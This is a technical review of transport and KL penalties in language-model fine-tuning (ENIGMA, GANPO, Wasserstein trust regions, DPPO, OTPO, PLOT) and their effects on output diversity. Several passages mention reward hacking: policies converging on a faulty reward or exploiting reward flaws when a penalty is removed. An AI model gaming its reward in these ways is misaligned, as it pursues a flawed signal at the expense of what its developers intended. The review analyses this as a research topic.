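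One benefit of this gradient is that it doesn't depend on differences in reward. If all four completions earn the same reward, GRPO's advantages are zero and give the policy nothing to learn from the prompt, but the transport term still provides a gradient.

ENIGMA describes no separate sampling from the reference, so both models almost certainly process the same completions, all generated by the policy. The disadvantage is that the penalty measures how differently the two models represent a given text, not whether the policy now generates different texts. The gradient has the same limit because ENIGMA's loss omits the part of the expected penalty's gradient that lowers the probability of texts with large penalties.

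KL, which is also an average over the trained policy's own outputs, has a similar problem. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that KL set-ups with unbiased gradients produced models that performed better both on tasks like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. ENIGMA includes no comparable test of its transport term.

### What a comparison of batches can miss

The Sinkhorn divergence compares two unordered sets of vectors. Suppose the reference model represents the completion for prompt A by a vector a and the completion for prompt B by a perpendicular vector b. If training swaps the two vectors, both representations have changed completely, but the two sets are identical, so the penalty is zero.

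Training would have to pass through larger penalties to reach the swapped state. As the two vectors turn towards each other, the penalty rises to about 0.29 at the halfway point, where they meet. After that, each vector is closer to the other prompt's reference vector, and the penalty pulls it towards that reference. Small steps from the starting model are therefore unlikely to swap well-separated vectors. Swapping close vectors raises the penalty much less, and four completions of the same prompt probably have close vectors. GRPO compares these same completions with one another when it assigns rewards.

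Both models read the same completions, so each completion's two vectors are already paired, and the trainer could average the cost over these pairs. The exact transport cost can never exceed this average, because the pairing is one of the plans that transport minimises over. Transport therefore only discards the pairing information, unless the aim is to let the model rearrange its representations freely as long as their overall distribution stays the same.

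Paired measurements suggest that such rearrangement happens in supervised fine-tuning. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared each held-out entity's representation before and after training. The average cosine distance reached about 0.11 under ordinary fine-tuning and settled near 0.05 under self-distillation, which trains a model towards its own earlier outputs. Under ordinary fine-tuning each entity's nearest neighbours also changed, so the representations had moved relative to one another and not just shifted together.

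The blur removes further detail because, as Feydy and colleagues explain, a Sinkhorn divergence moves from optimal transport towards a simpler distance as the entropic strength grows. With squared distances as the cost, that limit depends only on the gap between the two sets' averages. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also measures hidden-state drift as the distance between average vectors, which stays at zero if half the vectors move one way and half move equally far in the opposite direction. How close ENIGMA comes to this limit depends on the typical angle between its vectors, which Seneque and colleagues don't report. If most of them lie within 10 degrees of one another, the penalty does little more than compare averages.

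Averaging hidden states over tokens can hide further differences between the policy and the reference. The adapters leave the output layer unchanged, so if the two models had the same last-layer state at every token, they would also give the same next-token probabilities. Equal average states don't guarantee this. For example, suppose a completion has two positions, with two candidate tokens at each. The reference's logit (the score that a softmax turns into a probability) is 2 higher for the first token at one position, and 2 higher for the second token at the other. If the policy swaps the two hidden states, it reverses both differences. The average state stays the same, but the KL divergence is 1.52 at each position.

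A change at one decisive token also adds very little to the penalty, even if that token is the answer. If 200 tokens have similar hidden states and one state rotates by 90 degrees, the average rotates by about 0.3 degrees, which gives a ground cost of about 0.000013.

Sharing the texts does have a statistical benefit, because an unchanged model then has a penalty of exactly zero at any batch size. If each model wrote its own completions, two identical models would produce different batches, and the penalty would be above zero by chance. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018) shows that the estimation error of exact transport with n samples in d dimensions shrinks only as n^(−1/d). For Gemma-3-1B, whose hidden states have 1,152 dimensions, a larger batch would barely reduce this error. The error of a Sinkhorn divergence shrinks as 1/√n, though with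 a constant that depends on the entropic strength. Separate texts would let the penalty reflect changes in which texts the model writes, but they would add this noise and require generating every reference completion.

### Results from four runs

Seneque and colleagues trained two models with ENIGMA and two with GRPO alone, without the transport or mutual-information terms. One GRPO-only run used the format reward, and the other added random noise to the reward to break ties. One ENIGMA run used a principle set with a high "Sufficiency Index", and the other used a set with a low one. This score mostly reflects how much more strongly completions are associated with the intended principles than with a set of negative ones.

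The table gives GPQA and TruthfulQA results after 2,000 steps. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. The next two columns show how far the next-token distribution at the last token had moved from the reference, and the last column shows the transport cost during training.

| Run | GPQA | TruthfulQA | Jensen–Shannon | Hellinger | Transport cost |
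|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.136 | 0.381 | – | – | – |
| GRPO, format reward | 0.141 | 0.361 | 0.234 | 0.509 | – |
| GRPO, format reward and noise | 0.183 | 0.339 | 0.103 | 0.251 | – |
| ENIGMA, high index | 0.205 | 0.502 | 0.149 | 0.245 | 0.036 |
| ENIGMA, low index | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.008 | 0.070 | 0.064 |

The high-index run improved on the starting model on both benchmarks. The low-index run had the best GPQA score but by far the worst TruthfulQA score. Seneque and colleagues conclude that good principles explain the difference, and that the low-index model learned surface features.

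The gap of 0.262 on TruthfulQA between the two ENIGMA runs may also be random variation. The two principle sets contain the same nine positive principles and differ only in the negative ones, which a language model generated. Yet the paper says that the comparison principles used in training came from the positive pool, so it is unclear how the negatives could have affected training. If they didn't, the two runs differed only in their random draws. The paper mentions ordinary variation between seeds but gives no figures for it.

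The benchmark gains are also hard to interpret. GPQA offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 0.25, and every model in the table scores below that. The starting model probably lost many points because the scoring program couldn't find an answer in its output. Training on the required tags could fix that without making the model better at science. The high-index run beat GRPO with noise by only 10 questions out of 448, less than one standard error.

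The TruthfulQA score compares an answer's wording with lists of true and false answers, and "I have no comment" counts as true. The high-index model gave that reply when asked what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. A model that declined more often would score higher, and the paper doesn't report how often each model declined.

None of the four runs isolates the effect of the transport penalty. ENIGMA differs from the GRPO-only runs in the transport penalty, the mutual-information loss and the extra reward, any of which could have caused the changes. The GRPO-only runs are also weak comparisons. In the run with only the format reward, every completion in a group earned the same reward by step 2,000, and the gradient had fallen to zero. The other run broke ties with a random signal.

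The drift measurements don't show that the penalty worked either. The high-index run moved about as far from the reference as GRPO with noise, further by Jensen–Shannon divergence and slightly less by Hellinger distance. The paper lists a transport cost of zero for both GRPO-only runs, presumably because the term was switched off, so there is no baseline for judging whether the penalty reduced even the transport cost. The penalty's weight was also small. If the reported costs are unweighted, the penalty added 0.0004 to the loss in the high-index run and 0.0006 in the low-index run, and with this ground cost it could never add more than 0.02.

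The two ENIGMA runs show how loosely the different measures of drift are related. The low-index run had the larger transport cost, equivalent to every vector turning by about 21 degrees, compared with 15 degrees for the high-index run. But its last-token distribution hardly moved, while the high-index run's moved substantially. The low-index run's TruthfulQA score also fell by 0.141, so its answers changed a lot despite the small shift at the last token.

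Repeating ENIGMA over several seeds with the transport weight set to zero would show what the transport term contributes. A third condition with the paired average cost would show whether transport does better than matching each completion with itself.

### Distance in hidden states and changes in behaviour

Other studies find that movement in hidden states poorly predicts a model's behaviour. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked models through supervised fine-tuning and found that their representations moved steadily further from the starting point, even while some measures of behaviour partly recovered.

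*DLLM-JEPA* (2026) fine-tuned a language model that fills in masked words, adding an objective on its internal representations. On school mathematics problems, the averaged hidden states moved further from the base model's than under ordinary fine-tuning. With either method, accuracy on 500 general-knowledge questions stayed within about half a percentage point of the base model's 57.4%.

Limiting changes to representations can also do harm. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models with a penalty that anchored them to their base model. The strongest penalty reduced representation drift the most but restricted learning too much. The best reward model used a coefficient a hundred times smaller. None of these studies used a transport penalty, but they give reason to doubt that a smaller distance between averaged hidden states means safer or better behaviour.

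### A discriminator in place of transport

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, penalise changes in hidden states without optimal transport. Their method, GANPO, adds a penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses without sampling from the policy. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the policy's last-layer states on these responses from the reference model's, while the policy learns to make them harder to distinguish. With an unrestricted discriminator, the penalty is zero only if the two distributions of states are equal.

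GANPO can respond to changes in the order of states or at a single token, which ENIGMA can miss. Its discriminator is a small transformer that reads the whole sequence of states, with their positions, before averaging. But it still compares distributions, scoring each representation against the average score of the other model's batch. Swapping representations between prompts would leave the two distributions equal, as in ENIGMA.

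GANPO raised the length-adjusted win rate in all four tests on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare responses with those of a fixed model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

| Model and base method | Without GANPO | With GANPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, DPO | 27.79 | 29.69 |
| Gemma2-2B, SimPO | 36.03 | 36.74 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 32.34 | 33.87 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 48.31 | 50.48 |

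Each win rate is based on 805 prompts and has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points, so no single gain is conclusive, though all four are positive. Training time rose by 4% with DPO on Gemma2-2B but by 50% with SimPO, which otherwise doesn't need to run a reference model.

Jiang and colleagues compare GANPO with simpler penalties, a test that ENIGMA lacks. On Gemma2-2B with DPO, a fixed squared-error comparison of the representations gave a length-adjusted win rate of 27.03, and a small feed-forward discriminator gave 27.52, both slightly below plain DPO's 27.79. Only the transformer discriminator helped, which suggests that keeping hidden states close is not enough. The discriminator is also trained to separate preferred from rejected responses, as well as the policy from the reference, so part of the gain could come from using the preference labels a second time.

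Jiang and colleagues also tested the models at higher sampling temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more common. Between temperatures 0 and 1, DPO's accuracy at following checkable instructions fell by nearly 20%, and GANPO's fell less. At temperatures of 1.5 and 2, the discriminator's scores correlated with those of a strong reward model at 0.59 and 0.52, while the correlations for a reward model trained on the same preference data were only 0.14 and −0.50. They call this reward model's poor correlation reward hacking, but no policy had been trained against it. The result shows a reward model failing on unfamiliar text, which is a precondition for reward hacking. They do not measure how far the hidden states moved under either method, so the claim that GANPO better preserves the model's internal geometry rests on these indirect results.

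## Transport limits on single updates and transport in preference losses

Transport distances are also used in training methods that do not penalise distance from the reference model. Some methods use them to limit how far each update moves the policy from the previous one, and others use them in losses for training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The formulas resemble those of a drift penalty, but neither use directly limits how far the policy ends up from the reference model.

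### Wasserstein trust regions

Reinforcement learning estimates the advantage of each action from data that the current policy generated. These estimates become unreliable once the policy changes much, so many algorithms keep each update within a trust region, a set of policies close to the current one. The usual measure of closeness is KL. Song and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance instead, and in each state their update maximises

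Σ π_new(a) · A(a) − β · W(π_new, π_old),

where A(a) is the advantage of action a. The solution follows the same relocation rule as a transport penalty towards the reference, with advantages in place of rewards.

With exact advantages, this update never makes the policy worse, for any β. Probability moves only where the gain in advantage is at least β times the ground cost. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so the new policy's average advantage in each state is at least β times the cost of the moves in that state. Adding these averages over the states the new policy visits gives the improvement in expected reward. If the advantage estimates can be wrong by up to ε, the guaranteed improvement shrinks by 2ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for later rewards.

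Language-model fine-tuning usually doesn't discount, so γ is 1 and this error term is infinite. For responses of at most T tokens, the same argument gives an error term of 2εT. With 256 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, the term is 5.12, which makes the guarantee vacuous if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The update also needs the advantage of every action in a state. That is feasible in Song and colleagues' test environments, most of which have only a few actions, but language-model training provides outcomes only for sampled tokens.

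In a simulated taxi task, the policy trained with a transport limit had a successful drop-off rate of 0.753, while a policy trained with a KL trust region reached the time limit without a successful drop-off. But PPO did best on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

Terpin and colleagues make the limit practical for continuous actions. They cap the average transport cost over states at ε and show that the whole problem reduces to finding one number, the multiplier λ that minimises

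λ · ε + E[ max over a′ of (A(a′) − λ · C(a, a′)) ].

Their algorithm therefore never has to compute a transport distance. But a cap on the average distance allows a large change in a few states if the policy hardly changes in the others. In a language model, one of those states could be the position of a decisive token. Zhu and colleagues warn in their survey that such a cap does not by itself guarantee improvement.

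*Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) compares whole trajectories instead of single actions. An embedding map turns each trajectory into a point, such as its final state or its total reward, so a policy becomes a distribution over points. The paper's behaviour-guided policy gradient subtracts a multiple of the entropic transport cost between the new and previous policies' points. Transport needs only samples and a ground cost, whereas KL would require the probability of each point, which is hard to compute when many trajectories map to the same point. The method learns the dual variables as functions that give high scores to behaviour that has become more common, and the penalty discourages that behaviour.

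On six simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each, this method outperformed a KL trust region. But those experiments used the list of actions as the embedding, so they are better evidence for the transport cost than for comparing behaviour more broadly. The general objective can compare the policy with any distribution, so replacing the previous policy with a frozen reference model would turn the trust region into a drift penalty.

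### How small steps add up

A limit on each update is measured from the latest policy. If each update can move the policy a transport distance of up to δ, k updates can move it up to kδ from where it started.

In the four-word example, where table has a mistaken reward of 0.9, suppose that each update moves to the highest-reward policy within a transport distance of 0.05 of the previous one. Probability first moves from cat to kitten, then from dog to table, and finally from kitten to table. After 22 updates, all the probability is on table, although every update stayed within the limit. A transport penalty towards the reference with β = 1 would have left table's probability at 0.05.

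In this single-choice problem, each KL-penalised update multiplies the probabilities by exp(r / β) and rescales them. So k updates with coefficient β give the same policy as one update with a KL penalty towards the starting model and coefficient β / k. For example, twenty updates with β = 1 give the same policy as one with β = 0.05, which puts almost all the probability on "table".

With a Wasserstein penalty, if β is fixed and the ground cost is a true distance, any move that is worthwhile in two steps is also worthwhile in one. A second exact update therefore changes nothing in the single-choice problem. This no longer holds if β falls during training, as it does in most of Song and colleagues' experiments. They prove that as β approaches zero, repeated updates converge to the policy with the highest expected reward. That is the aim when the reward is correct, but if the reward model is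 faulty, the policy also converges on its errors.

Squared distances also remove the protection. Moving a unit of probability a distance of 1 gives a squared distance of 1 in a single step, but a total of only 0.1 in ten steps of 0.1. Several updates can then move probability through intermediate words to a word that a single update would not reach.

### Updates that follow the gradient of value

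Robot control permits another kind of transport update. An action there is a list of numbers, such as the forces on each joint, so a learned value function can indicate which small change to the action would increase the expected reward. Pfau, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Policy Optimization*, shift the policy's probability in that direction. (Song and colleagues use the same name for their different method.) The update to the policy's parameters θ is

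θ_new = θ + F⁻¹ · E[ ∇_θ ∇_a log π(a|s) · ∇_a Q(s, a) ].

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s. F is the Fisher information matrix, which rescales the step according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy.

Transport determines the direction of this step, while a KL penalty towards a past version of the policy limits its size in the implemented algorithm. Pfau and colleagues found that without regularisation, training collapsed prematurely onto a deterministic policy. Because their algorithm still uses KL, their results are not evidence about replacing it with a transport penalty. Pfau and colleagues also show that for normally distributed policies, which they used in their experiments, the exact update equals the ordinary policy gradient on average. Any advantage in that case would have to come from less noisy estimates or from the approximations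 in the implementation.

*Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the transport penalty into each update. The update maximises the expected value minus W₂² / (2η), plus an entropy bonus with coefficient τ, where W₂ is the 2-Wasserstein distance to the previous policy and η is the step size. The algorithm first shifts each action a to roughly a + η · ∇_a Q, then adds Gaussian noise with variance 2τη to account for the entropy bonus. Under the paper's assumptions, the gap to the best policy shrinks by a constant factor with each update.

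Neither method carries over directly to tokens, because tokens are discrete and "cat" cannot be shifted slightly in the direction of higher value. One could compute the gradient with respect to the token's embedding instead, but the shifted embedding would generally not belong to any token. The value function would not have been trained on such points, and rounding to the nearest token would undo any small step.

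*JKO-GRPO* (Kwon, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also trains robot policies but needs no value gradient. It samples a group of actions in the same state and computes their advantages as GRPO does. An action moves towards another in the group only if the gain in advantage exceeds the squared distance between them divided by 2τ, where τ is here the step size. To make this rule less abrupt, the method uses a weighted average of the group's actions as each action's target. The policy then learns to produce that target from the same random noise that produced the original action.

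Unlike two arm movements, two tokens cannot be averaged to produce a third. The earlier step, finding a better neighbour within a group, needs only rewards and distances, so it could in principle apply to a GRPO group of written answers, given a ground cost between texts. Kwon and colleagues combine their transport loss with a clipped GRPO objective and no KL penalty towards the pretrained policy. They report higher success rates in all 13 unseen scenes of ManiSkill, a simulated manipulation benchmark.

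### Divergence limits for language models

Recent language-model work has also changed how training limits each update, but without a ground cost. PPO and GRPO clip updates based on the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ratio is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. If a rare token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and clipping applies, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. A common token falling from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability, but its ratio of 0.81 is within the usual clipping range.

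Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), ignores a sampled token's gradient when the update pushes the token's probability further from its old value and the divergence (KL or total variation) between the old and new next-token distributions exceeds a threshold. To save memory, DPPO usually treats all tokens other than the sampled one as a single outcome. Total variation then equals the change in the sampled token's probability, which is 0.0099 for the rare token and 0.19 for the common one.

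Since total variation treats all tokens as equally unlike one another, this version of DPPO approximates a transport limit that ignores meaning.

Qi and colleagues first tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. Training without a limit eventually collapsed, even at a very low learning rate, while DPPO remained stable. At most 0.5% of updates caused most of the instability, by lowering a token's probability by more than 0.5 because it appeared in a poorly scoring answer. Blocking only these updates prevented the collapse. In five larger experiments on mathematics, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO with clipping. It also achieved higher reward when training against a learned reward model, but this can result from reward hacking as well as from better answers.

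Other work changes how the limit operates. *TROLL* (2025) adjusts each next-token distribution to satisfy a KL limit, which preserves gradient information that clipping would discard. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPPO applies the same threshold at every position. A successor to DPPO replaces the cut-off with a smooth penalty that pulls back tokens that cross the limit instead of ignoring them.

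*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that ignoring a token's gradient changes the direction of the update but leaves the policy as far outside the trust region as before. It therefore excludes the whole response if any of its tokens breaks the limit.

Even a policy that stays within the limit everywhere can produce responses very different from the old policy's, because small changes also add up over positions. If an update moves 0.01 of probability at each position to tokens that the old policy never used, 92% of 256-token responses will contain at least one such token.

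### Transport plans that weight tokens

For a chosen response and a rejected one, the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is −log σ(β · Δ), where σ is the logistic function. Δ is the sum of the policy-to-reference log-ratios over the chosen response's tokens, minus the same sum for the rejected response. Every token has a weight of 1, so a long response can influence Δ more than a short one.

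Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, use a transport plan to choose different weights. Their method, OTPO, takes the last-layer hidden state of each token in both responses. The ground cost M(i, j) is the Euclidean distance between the states of chosen token i and rejected token j. OTPO then finds the plan Γ that minimises

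Σ Γ(i, j) · M(i, j) + ε₁ · Σ Γ(i, j) · log Γ(i, j) + ε₂ · (KL(row sums, 1) + KL(column sums, 1)).

The first term is the transport cost and the second is an entropy term. The last term makes the transport unbalanced, meaning that a token's total is penalized for differing from 1 but not required to equal it. The row sums become the weights of the chosen tokens, and the column sums become the weights of the rejected tokens. OTPO rescales each set of weights to sum to the length of the shorter response, then multiplies the log-ratios in Δ by these weights.

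Transport here moves weight between the tokens of two finished texts. The reference model appears only in the log-ratios, as in ordinary DPO, and the training loss does not include the transport cost.

Tokens with a close counterpart in the other response receive the most weight. For an isolated pair, the minimisation gives a weight proportional to exp(−M / (ε₁ + 2ε₂)). Li and colleagues reason that content common to both responses is more likely to address the question. But if two answers differ only in naming Paris or Lyon as the capital of France, the decisive words may receive less weight than the words around them. Even with high weights, a shared opening contributes little to learning, because identical tokens after identical text have identical log-ratios, which cancel in Δ when their weights are equal.

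OTPO beat DPO in all four combinations of two Llama models and two datasets, raising the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 2.6% to 10.9%. Its lead over the other baselines was only 1.0% to 3.8%. Several of those methods also reduce the influence of length, so the smaller leads better indicate what the transport plan adds. A lead of one percentage point is well within this benchmark's sampling error. On TL;DR summaries, OTPO's win rate on 256 test posts was 8.6% above the best alternative's. This lead is about two standard errors if the figure is in percentage points and the judgments are independent.

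### A transport loss towards preferred tokens

Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PLOT*, add a transport distance directly to the loss of an existing method such as DPO or supervised fine-tuning:

L = L_original + α · W(Q, P), with α = 8.

Q is the model's output distribution over tokens, and P is a target distribution built from the preference data. To compute P, PLOT subtracts each token's frequency in rejected responses from its frequency in preferred ones. It then shifts all the differences equally so that the lowest is zero, and rescales them to sum to 1. The loss therefore pulls the model towards a set of preferred tokens, not towards its starting point.

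The ground cost between two tokens is the difference between the lengths, or norms, of their embeddings:

C(i, j) = | ‖e(i)‖ − ‖e(j)‖ |.

This makes the computation very fast, because each token is now a point on a line and the algorithm can sort tokens by norm and add up the gaps between the two cumulative distributions. But the transport cost ignores the direction of the embeddings, so it is zero between two unrelated tokens with equal norms, even if their embeddings point in opposite directions. The formula therefore gives little reason to expect the cost to capture semantic relationships between tokens, although the paper describes it that way.

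The target also contains less preference information than its construction suggests. With n tokens in the vocabulary, a frequency difference of d and a lowest difference of −m, a token's target probability works out as

P = (1 + d / m) / n.

A token that is equally common in preferred and rejected responses gets a probability of 1/n, as under a uniform distribution. Even a token with d = 2m gets only 3/n, or about 0.002% with a vocabulary of 128,000. The target is the same for every prompt and position, so the added loss may mainly encourage the model to spread its probability over tokens with different norms.

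PLOT nevertheless reduced the success rate of attacks designed to draw out harmful answers, across three models, four training methods and six kinds of attack. One attack's success rate fell from 25.75% to 16.92% on Llama-3.2-3B trained with DPO, and another's fell from 53.44% to 49.15% on Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning. Repeating the training with an exactly uniform target would show how much of this improvement depends on the preference data, and shuffling the norms among tokens would test whether the ground cost matters.

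## Effects on output diversity

Reinforcement fine-tuning tends to make a model's responses to the same prompt more alike. This is a drawback for brainstorming, fiction, and mathematics problems where a user samples many attempts and keeps a correct one. It can also limit further training, because a policy that always gives the same answer can't produce a better one to reinforce. Whether a transport penalty reduces this loss of diversity depends partly on how diversity is measured.

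### Measures of diversity

Five measures are common in this literature. Entropy is the average of −log π(y) over the policy's own responses, and it is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. It usually appears per token in training logs. The share of distinct n-grams is the number of different runs of n words in a set of responses, divided by the total number of runs. Embedding spread is the average distance between responses after a second model turns each one into a list of numbers. The number of distinct answers counts responses that differ in meaning. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct.

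Suppose a user asks which animal would make a good pet. A cat-only model outputs one of four sentences with equal probability: "A cat is a good pet", "Cats make great pets", "I would choose a cat" or "You could get a cat". A four-animal model also outputs one of four sentences with equal probability, but its sentences are "A cat is a good pet" and the same sentence with "dog", "fish" or "bird" in place of "cat".

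| Measure | Cat-only model | Four-animal model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the whole response | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Share of distinct two-word runs | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Distinct answers | 1 | 4 |
| Pass@4 if only fish is right | 0 | 0.68 |
| Pass@4 if only cat is right | 1 | 0.68 |

Entropy is the same for both models, and the n-gram measure is higher for the cat-only model, even though it has only one answer. Pass@k depends on accuracy as well as variety, so the cat-only model scores higher when cat is the right answer. Embedding spread depends on the encoder, and an encoder sensitive to wording could place the four-animal model's near-identical sentences close together.

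Counting distinct answers requires a rule for when two responses mean the same thing. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on human annotations to decide this. A response's diversity score is the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. In one of their examples, two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug", so those two each score 2/3 and the other two each score 1.

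The measures also give conflicting results on real models. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on ordinary user prompts and compared it with the starting model. The n-gram measure rose from 0.413 to 0.497, embedding spread fell from 0.220 to 0.193, and the number of distinct answers hardly changed (4.01 to 3.96).

### Why training with a KL penalty narrows outputs

The usual explanation concerns the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose we fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two separate peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve over one peak, because reverse KL is large when the curve puts probability where the target has little. Minimising forward KL stretches the curve over both peaks. Na and colleagues cite reverse KL's "mode-seeking" tendency as a known shortcoming of the KL penalty.

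GX-Chen and colleagues object that the bell curve settles on one peak only because it can't cover two. A language model can give separate probabilities to separate outputs, so with full optimisation either direction of the KL divergence can reach a target with several peaks. Diversity then depends on whether the target, which is the best policy for the given reward and penalty, has several peaks, and with a small β it usually has one.

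Two good answers with different rewards are equally likely at only one value of β, which is the reward gap divided by the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a common answer has a reward of 0.75, and an answer 6.7 times rarer has a reward of 1. The two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.13, and a larger β favours the common answer. At β = 0.01, the rarer answer is about ten billion times as likely as the common one.

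In another test, Qwen2.5-3B had to output 1 or 2, and either number earned the full reward. The runs used an ordinary KL penalty with several values of β and several random seeds, and all but one ended up producing only one of the numbers. In most cases that number was 1, which the starting model was more likely to output.

The formula for the optimum does not fully explain this result. When rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the starting model's odds between 1 and 2, so it would produce only one number if the starting model almost never produced the other, and it would never reverse the starting model's preference. If a run settled on 2, the training process must have caused it.

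In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse how sampling can lead training to favour some correct answers over others. In their analysis, a correct answer earns a reward only if it appears in a batch sampled from the starting model. Common answers are more likely to appear, which they call selection bias. With 16 samples, a correct answer with probability 0.10 appears at least once 81% of the time, while one with probability 0.01 appears only 15% of the time. The update then raises the probability of the correct answers that appeared and lowers the probability of those that didn't. In online training, the next batch comes from the updated policy, so an answer that misses one batch is less likely to appear in the next.

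Gai and colleagues also describe a reinforcement bias. When training rewards every correct answer, each gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. If the total probability of correct answers doubles, answers at 0.10 and 0.01 rise to 0.20 and 0.02. Their ratio stays the same, so reinforcement bias does not reduce diversity among correct answers. In this analysis, only selection bias does. Reinforcement bias also leaves the paper's diversity measure unchanged, because that measure adjusts for the total probability of correct answers.

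*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes mode collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability under the policy. If each update treats these scaled rewards as fixed, the policy stops changing once they are all equal, which happens when probabilities are proportional to rewards. Training then needs a KL penalty only to keep the policy near the reference or to encourage exploration.

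According to *SAGE*, a KL penalty can concentrate learning on the reasoning strategies a model already uses most, but a model trained without the penalty can exploit flaws in the reward. The SAGE method keeps the penalty but reshapes the reference distribution, using signals such as the model's uncertainty during reasoning.

### Tests of forward KL

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, defend the usual explanation, that reverse KL penalties reduce diversity, with experiments on mathematics and database queries using Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Training with a reverse KL penalty lowered pass@k below that of the starting model, and the trained models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. A model trained with reverse KL used a single style of solution, while one trained with forward KL used several. But training with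 no divergence penalty also lowered pass@k, so reverse KL can't be the only cause of the drop.

DPH-RL first samples several answers to each training question from the starting model and separates the questions it nearly always answers correctly from the rest. On the harder questions, training maximises the reward with no divergence penalty. On the mastered questions, training ignores the reward and minimises a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon loss. This loss is computed on stored correct answers from the starting model, so the reference model doesn't have to run during training. DPH-RL beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k.

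This design changes the direction of KL and also removes the penalty on hard questions. With forward KL, the loss amounts to supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers, which Li, Zhou and colleagues compare to rehearsal. The gain could come from the rehearsal, the removed penalty, or the direction of KL. Using a reverse KL loss on the mastered questions, with everything else unchanged, would separate these explanations.

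The results don't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues either. Their warning about forward KL applies when training maximises a reward and minimises the penalty on the same prompt, which DPH-RL never does. DPH-RL also differentiates its forward KL loss directly, which gives the correct gradient. The forward KL baseline in the WPR experiments probably used an incorrect gradient.

The usual explanation can still partly hold despite GX-Chen and colleagues' objection. KL-penalised training minimises the reverse KL from the policy to the optimum, so the policy may cover only part of the optimum if the network can't represent it or training stops early. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) similarly argues that GRPO reinforces the first high-reward answer it finds and stops exploring others. The paper's method, DMPO, builds a target distribution over each group of sampled answers and trains the policy towards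 it with an approximation of forward KL. This could stop one sampled answer from crowding out another, but it doesn't directly raise the probability of correct answers that the policy never samples.

### What theory predicts for a transport penalty

In theory, an exact transport penalty merges close variants and keeps distant groups of answers, so it should affect some measures of diversity more than others. The next table compares the KL and transport policies from the earlier four-word example that both earn a training reward of 0.395. The average distance is the expected ground cost between two independent draws from the policy. The last two columns leave out the word "table", whose reward was a mistake, and rescale the other probabilities.

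| Policy | Entropy | Average distance | Entropy without table | Average distance without table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.03 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| KL, β ≈ 0.37 | 1.33 | 0.55 | 1.04 | 0.25 |
| Transport, β = 1 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

The KL policy scores highest on the first two diversity measures largely because it outputs "table" about a third of the time. This is one reason to measure diversity only among acceptable answers. When "table" is excluded, the transport policy's entropy is 34% below the reference's, while its average distance is only 10% below. Most of the lost diversity is in the choice between "cat" and "kitten", which are close in meaning.

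The transport policy is still less varied than the KL policy on all four measures. At least in this example, the transport penalty changes which kinds of variety the policy loses but doesn't preserve more variety than the KL penalty.

WPR may behave differently, because its uncorrected entropic cost also spreads probability among close variants. Only measuring a trained model can show which effect dominates.

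### Evidence from WPR and ENIGMA

On TL;DR, the ten most probable next tokens were on average 5% closer together in embedding space after WPR training than after KL training (3.593 against 3.781). The reported errors are at most 0.005, so noise does not explain the difference. Na and colleagues call this greater semantic coherence, but it could equally mean that the WPR model's likely continuations are less varied.

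The average also gives all ten tokens equal weight. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.99, the other nine almost never appear in a response, yet 36 of the 45 pairs in the average are between those nine. Weighting each pair by the probabilities of its two tokens would better reflect what the model writes, and would give a measure like the average distance in the four-word example.

The result doesn't show whether WPR behaves as the theory predicts. Exact transport would remove close variants of the best token and could leave the remaining candidates further apart. The observed change is in the opposite direction, which fits better with the blur or with WPR's lower penalty for moving probability between close tokens.

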